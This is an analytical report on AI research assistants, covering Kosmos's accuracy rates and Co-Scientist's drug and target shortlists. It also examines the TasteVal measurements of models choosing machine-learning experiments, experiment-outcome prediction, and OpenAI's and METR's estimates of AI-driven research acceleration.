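*Kosmos* (2025) describes a system of the same name that works on data scientists already have. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, built it. A scientist supplies a data set and an open-ended objective, and Kosmos runs in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, some agents write code to analyse the data while others search the literature. They record their findings in a shared structured summary, which the system uses to decide what to do next. In an average run, Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Edison charged $200 a run at launch.

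Independent scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. The rate depended heavily on the kind of statement.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results of analysing the data | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims about published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The last row is the closest thing to a hit rate for combining facts that is available for any of these systems. Kosmos was right more than four times out of five when it reported a single fact, but much less often when it combined facts into a claim that neither the data nor the literature states alone. The rate for combined claims is based on only 19 statements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 80%, and the gap may be smaller than it looks. The statements also come from finished reports, which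 exclude whatever Kosmos had already filtered out.

*Kosmos* also reports that the number of valuable findings grows in proportion to the number of cycles, up to 20. That would be much better than the log-linear scaling seen in theorem proving, but the two results are hard to compare. The collaborators who supplied the data counted the findings and judged their value, which is a looser check than a proof in Lean. Twenty cycles on one rich data set may also end well before the easy findings run out. In a mathematical sweep, the system either solves a problem or doesn't, whereas a new analysis of a large data set nearly always finds something.

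If the share of correct interpretations stays at 58% as the run gets longer, the number of wrong ones grows in proportion too. The collaborators estimated that a 20-cycle run did about six months of their own work, but finding the wrong conclusions may take up much of the time saved. Edison has acknowledged that Kosmos often pursues unproductive lines of inquiry or results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, so Edison's staff often run it several times on one objective. A count of findings per run doesn't include the runs that the staff set aside.

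The paper highlights seven discoveries. Three match results that other scientists had reached but that Kosmos did not look up during its run, and the other four are new. Because these are selected examples, they are weak evidence of how many discoveries an average user should expect.

### What the funnels leave out

The table collects the results for which Co-Scientist's developers and collaborators report how many single drugs or targets they tested.

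| Search | Shortlist from the system | Tested | Passed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, drugs with some earlier evidence | 30 | 5 | 3 | Slower growth of leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia, drugs without earlier evidence | Top of a ranked list | 3 | 1 | Slower growth of leukaemia cells |
| Liver fibrosis, targets | 15 | 3 | 2 | Less scarring in organoids |
| Liver fibrosis, Peltz's own targets | None | 2 | 0 | Less scarring in organoids |

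The first three rows add up to six successes out of 11, or about 55%, compared with less than 1% in the unguided screens for coronavirus drugs. The 55% measures the system and the people working with it together, so it isn't the system's own hit rate. Oncologists chose leukaemia and picked five of the 30 shortlisted drugs, and nobody tested the other 25. The hit rate for the whole shortlist would have been 10% if those had all failed and 93% if they had all worked. The experts may also have picked drugs that they would have thought of without the system.

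The sample is so small that luck could account for most of the apparent success. A result of three out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The background rate matters just as much, and it may be high for leukaemia cells because approved drugs include many cancer drugs that kill dividing cells of every kind. Finding out how far three out of five exceeds that rate would require testing other drugs at the same doses in the same cells.

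Gottweis and colleagues measured ratings on 203 goals but report laboratory work in only three areas. They say they chose these areas as important problems that a laboratory could test, and that testing hypotheses on a large scale would have been infeasible.

A fair test would still be affordable, at least in cells. A laboratory could take one group of drugs from the system's ranking, a second chosen by experts who hadn't seen the ranking, and a third picked at random from the same list of 2,300. Technicians would test them all without knowing which group each drug came from. If 30% of the system's choices and 10% of the random ones were active, about 60 drugs in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The total of 180 is a fifth of the number that the network study of coronavirus drugs tested in a single screen. Testing every drug on the system's shortlist, not just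 the experts' favourites, would cost even less and would show whether the ranking predicts activity.

### Whether ideas were ever scarce

Many drug developers would say that a better supply of hypotheses doesn't address their main problem. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, usually because they act on the wrong target or turn out to be harmful. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes the blog In the Pipeline for *Science*, argued in *AI and Drug Discovery: Attacking the Right Problems* (2021) that lowering this failure rate would be worth far more than making the early stages of research faster or cheaper. He also argued that most AI tools worked on those early stages.

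The co-scientist systems' results fit this view fairly well. Co-Scientist produced 30 candidates for leukaemia, and the laboratory tested five. It produced 15 ideas for liver fibrosis, and the laboratory followed up three. The bacterial hypothesis took two days to produce, and most of Robin's two and a half months presumably went on laboratory work and writing the paper.

The developers can reply that a shortage of experiments makes good ideas more valuable. Google DeepMind complains that finding the right ideas is like looking for needles in a haystack. Kohli (2026), a research leader at the company, describes "root node" problems, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, whose solution helps solve many others. He expects AI agents that generate hypotheses to give scientists more time to decide what to ask.

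Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "ideas". Suppose a laboratory can run 20 experiments a year and one in ten of its own ideas works, giving it two successes a year. Another thousand ideas of the same quality would add nothing, since the laboratory couldn't test them, but a system that picked ideas with a one-in-five chance of working would double the successes with the same number of experiments. So a system's ability to choose hypotheses better than the scientists matters far more than the number it can generate. The evidence on whether systems can choose better consists of five targets in one liver study and eleven rankings that are hard to distinguish from chance.

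Lowe's objection would still apply to a system that was very good at choosing drugs for cell tests, because a drug can do as well in cells as binimetinib and still do little for patients. The objection would be much weaker if a system's rankings predicted the results of clinical trials, but that can't be checked quickly because trials take years.

One limit that is easier to remove is Co-Scientist's access to existing findings. Gottweis and colleagues point out that it can read only open-access papers and has little access to negative results, since scientists rarely publish failed experiments. An experienced researcher often knows from colleagues that a compound is toxic or that an assay gives misleading readings, and avoids wasting months on it. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both want AI systems to have more of this unpublished material.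 Somebody already knows these facts, but a search of the published literature can't find them however much computation it uses.

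## Choosing experiments in machine-learning research

Biologists wait weeks for a cell test and years for a clinical trial, whereas machine-learning researchers run their experiments on a computer. They change the training data or the code, train the model, and compute its score on data it hasn't seen. The scoring is automatic, like proof checking in Lean, but the researcher has to pay for the training first.

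Suppose Ana and Ben are trying to reach the same score. They use the same kind of chip and check their results the same way, and each training run takes two hours on one chip. Ana succeeds on her twentieth run, after 40 hours. Ben succeeds on his tenth, after 20 hours, because he knew enough to skip ten runs that would have failed. At $2.50 per chip-hour, Ana spends $100 and Ben $50. If each run needed 1,000 chips, they would spend $100,000 and $50,000, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would get twice as many results a month from Ben. Economists' models of prioritised search describe this saving, in which prior knowledge reduces the number of experiments needed per result.

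### Eight tasks and 24 experts

People usually call Ben's advantage *research taste*. *TastyBench* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides it into choosing what to work on and choosing how to work on it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose how to work on a problem.

One set of eight open-ended tasks includes selecting training data, training small language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tasks are kept secret so that solutions can't end up in a model's training data, but one unused task has been published. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, yet each language counts equally in the score. The researcher has to decide how much text to take from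 each language, which pages to throw out and how often to repeat pages in the scarce languages.

Jaffe and Sherburn separated choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test could only describe experiments and read reports on them. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming in every attempt, using a single H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. The agent could not suggest experiments or interpret results. Each attempt had 40 hours of chip time. The median attempt by a model lasted 48 hours, so running experiments took up most of it, whereas checking takes up little of the time in theorem proving.

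Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and the same limits. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

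### How efficiency is defined

A model and an expert rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 of its 40 hours, its efficiency is 40/20, or 2. If the expert passes the model's final score after four hours, the model's efficiency is 4/40, or 0.1. Each model made six attempts per task, and Jaffe and Sherburn average its efficiency over attempts and then over tasks.

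This comparison gives little information about a model far better or far worse than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared each model with whichever of three references was closest to it in time (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0), and used models within range of two references to convert between those references. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from a comparison with Opus 5.0, converted into expert units.

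In the table, a final score of 0 is that of a deliberately weak solution and 1 is that of the best expert.

| Researcher | Efficiency | Final score | Experiments proposed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 37 |
| o3 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 33 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 85 |

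Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with less than half the chip time. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ greatly between tasks. The comparison also favors the experts, because it uses the best of about three experts per task but averages all of the model's attempts.

Opus 5.5 proposed half as many experiments as the best experts, but it did not necessarily train half as many models. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 often bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

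### Two different growth rates

Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the logarithm of efficiency against release date for models that were the best available when they came out. One straight line fitted poorly, so they split it in two at the date that most improved the fit, which was 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 was released. Efficiency doubled every 14 months before then and has doubled every three months since, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5 months. Comparing every model directly with the experts, without the chain of references, gave almost the same rate.

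The final scores show no such acceleration and have doubled about every 15 months over the whole period. Both trends can hold because experiments late in an attempt add less than early ones, so a model that matches the expert in half the time doesn't get twice as far by the end. From GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, efficiency doubled between six and seven times while the final score rose by 0.92, or roughly 0.15 per doubling. Success in proofs likewise rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of spending.

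Better models keep finding improvements for longer. After the first 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts improved their chosen solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 typically spent the remaining time adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

Thinking can replace some experiments. Opus 5.0's efficiency was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to keep thinking while experiments ran. It began writing down numerical predictions and listing the conditions under which it would stop a run. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version and cost 53% more, but the interval for that ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no gain.

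### What the solutions were made of

Claude Fable 5.0, with web access, sorted 540 of the models' final solutions to these tasks into four classes. *Tuned* solutions followed an existing recipe, *composed* solutions combined published components that nobody had put together before, *modified* solutions changed a component's structure, and *invented* solutions had a component that didn't exist in the literature. Composed solutions were the majority in every group of attempts with an efficiency of at least 0.5, and tuned solutions were the majority below that.

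None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the best tenth of attempts. Of the experts' solutions, 72% were composed, 20% were tuned, 8% were modified and none were invented.

On these tasks, the best people and the best models were doing the same kind of search, and the models had become faster at it. This doesn't show that machine learning never needs new components, because an expert with one chip and 40 hours has little reason to risk time on an invention, and a language model assigned the labels.

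### What the comparison leaves out

Jaffe and Sherburn picked the problems, so TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. They also gave every task a quick, reliable score, while in real research people often have to build their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06, but with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts didn't try the tasks with hidden scoring, and their efficiency might have fallen there too.

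Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. A researcher who doesn't know how much scores vary by chance accepts more bad candidates, even when the score is computed perfectly.

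The experiments were small as well. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, whose cost was mostly salary. On one chip, an efficiency of 2.3 saves less than $60 of computing. It would be worth far more in a laboratory whose experiments use thousands of chips, but TasteVal has no tasks of that size. A large cluster also runs most experiments in parallel, which leaves fewer chances to learn from one before choosing the next.

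Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model. The share of simulations in which better taste alone makes AI research speed up faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to pick problems improves as fast as the ability to pick experiments, and that the rate on one chip holds at the largest scale.

### Predicting results without running anything

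A researcher who could predict every result could skip every experiment that would fail. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested how well models can do this. Three models proposed changes to working solutions for eight old competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and carried them out. Five models predicted the new score from the code and the proposed change. The team had 269 ideas after removing failed runs.

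The best predictor, Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained 49% of the variation in outcomes. The weakest, the open model Kimi K3, scored 69% and 13%. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation for classifying toxic comments but 39% for identifying dog breeds. Opus 5.5 also predicted large changes to be only about 60% of their real size. That wouldn't affect a ranking of ideas, but it would matter to a laboratory deciding whether an idea is worth its cost.

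Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas whose effects follow a bell curve, and can test only one. The best of the 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical idea. On these figures, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks first will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations better, as good as the laboratory would get by testing 16 ideas picked at random and keeping the best. Kimi K3's first choice would be about as good as the best of three picked at random.

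The real saving is probably smaller. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and those are likely to be easier to spot than the weaker ideas in a list where every idea was meant to help. The competitions are also public, so the models may have already learned what worked in them.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar test on 1,173 experiments from their own non-public tasks. They measured errors relative to how much scores usually moved between experiments. Predicting that each score would match the last one gave an error of 0.61, and a perfect predictor would still be off by about 0.21, because identical runs give different scores. The best models have closed about half of that gap. The error has been falling by about 0.05 a year, and on that trend models would close 90% of the gap in 2030. Prediction has improved much more gradually than efficiency. Either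 small gains in prediction save a lot of computing, or most of the recent progress came from elsewhere, such as proposing better experiments.

Other groups have built prediction into the search itself. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) pairs a language model that proposes changes with a statistical model trained on the results so far. The statistical model estimates how well each candidate will do and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the system uses both to decide what to test. On a public task of improving the training code for a small language model, the system cut the small model's error 2.4 times as much as a language model that only reflected on its own results, using the same kind of chip. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a program will output, including whether it will crash. The search skips the run when the prediction has a high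 enough confidence level.

### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

TasteVal isolates the choice of experiments, whereas OpenAI's published figures on its own laboratory mostly concern carrying them out. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' work, and people still set the priorities.

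In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated that agents working without help completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Longer tasks need more supervision. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours.

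The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 by the November report. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). These sums cover all use of the agents, so dividing them by the success rates wouldn't give a cost per completed task.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run its Astra models, for security reasons. The following week, the chips assigned to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models. They evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if chips limited the laboratory's research more than ideas did. It is unknown whether the replacement experiments were as valuable.

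OpenAI can observe thousands of real tasks that no outsider sees, so its figures are good evidence that its staff delegate more work to agents and that the agents succeed more often. They are much weaker evidence that research is going faster. Researchers choose what to delegate, so the success rate can rise because the agents improved or because researchers learned which tasks the agents do well. The rate can also understate progress if researchers start delegating harder work. A model judged whether each task in the September figures had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had more chips by then. OpenAI acknowledges most of these problems.

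An outside check can remove some of the conflict of interest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance tentatively explained about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, as TasteVal's did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers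 can't check how METR weighed it.
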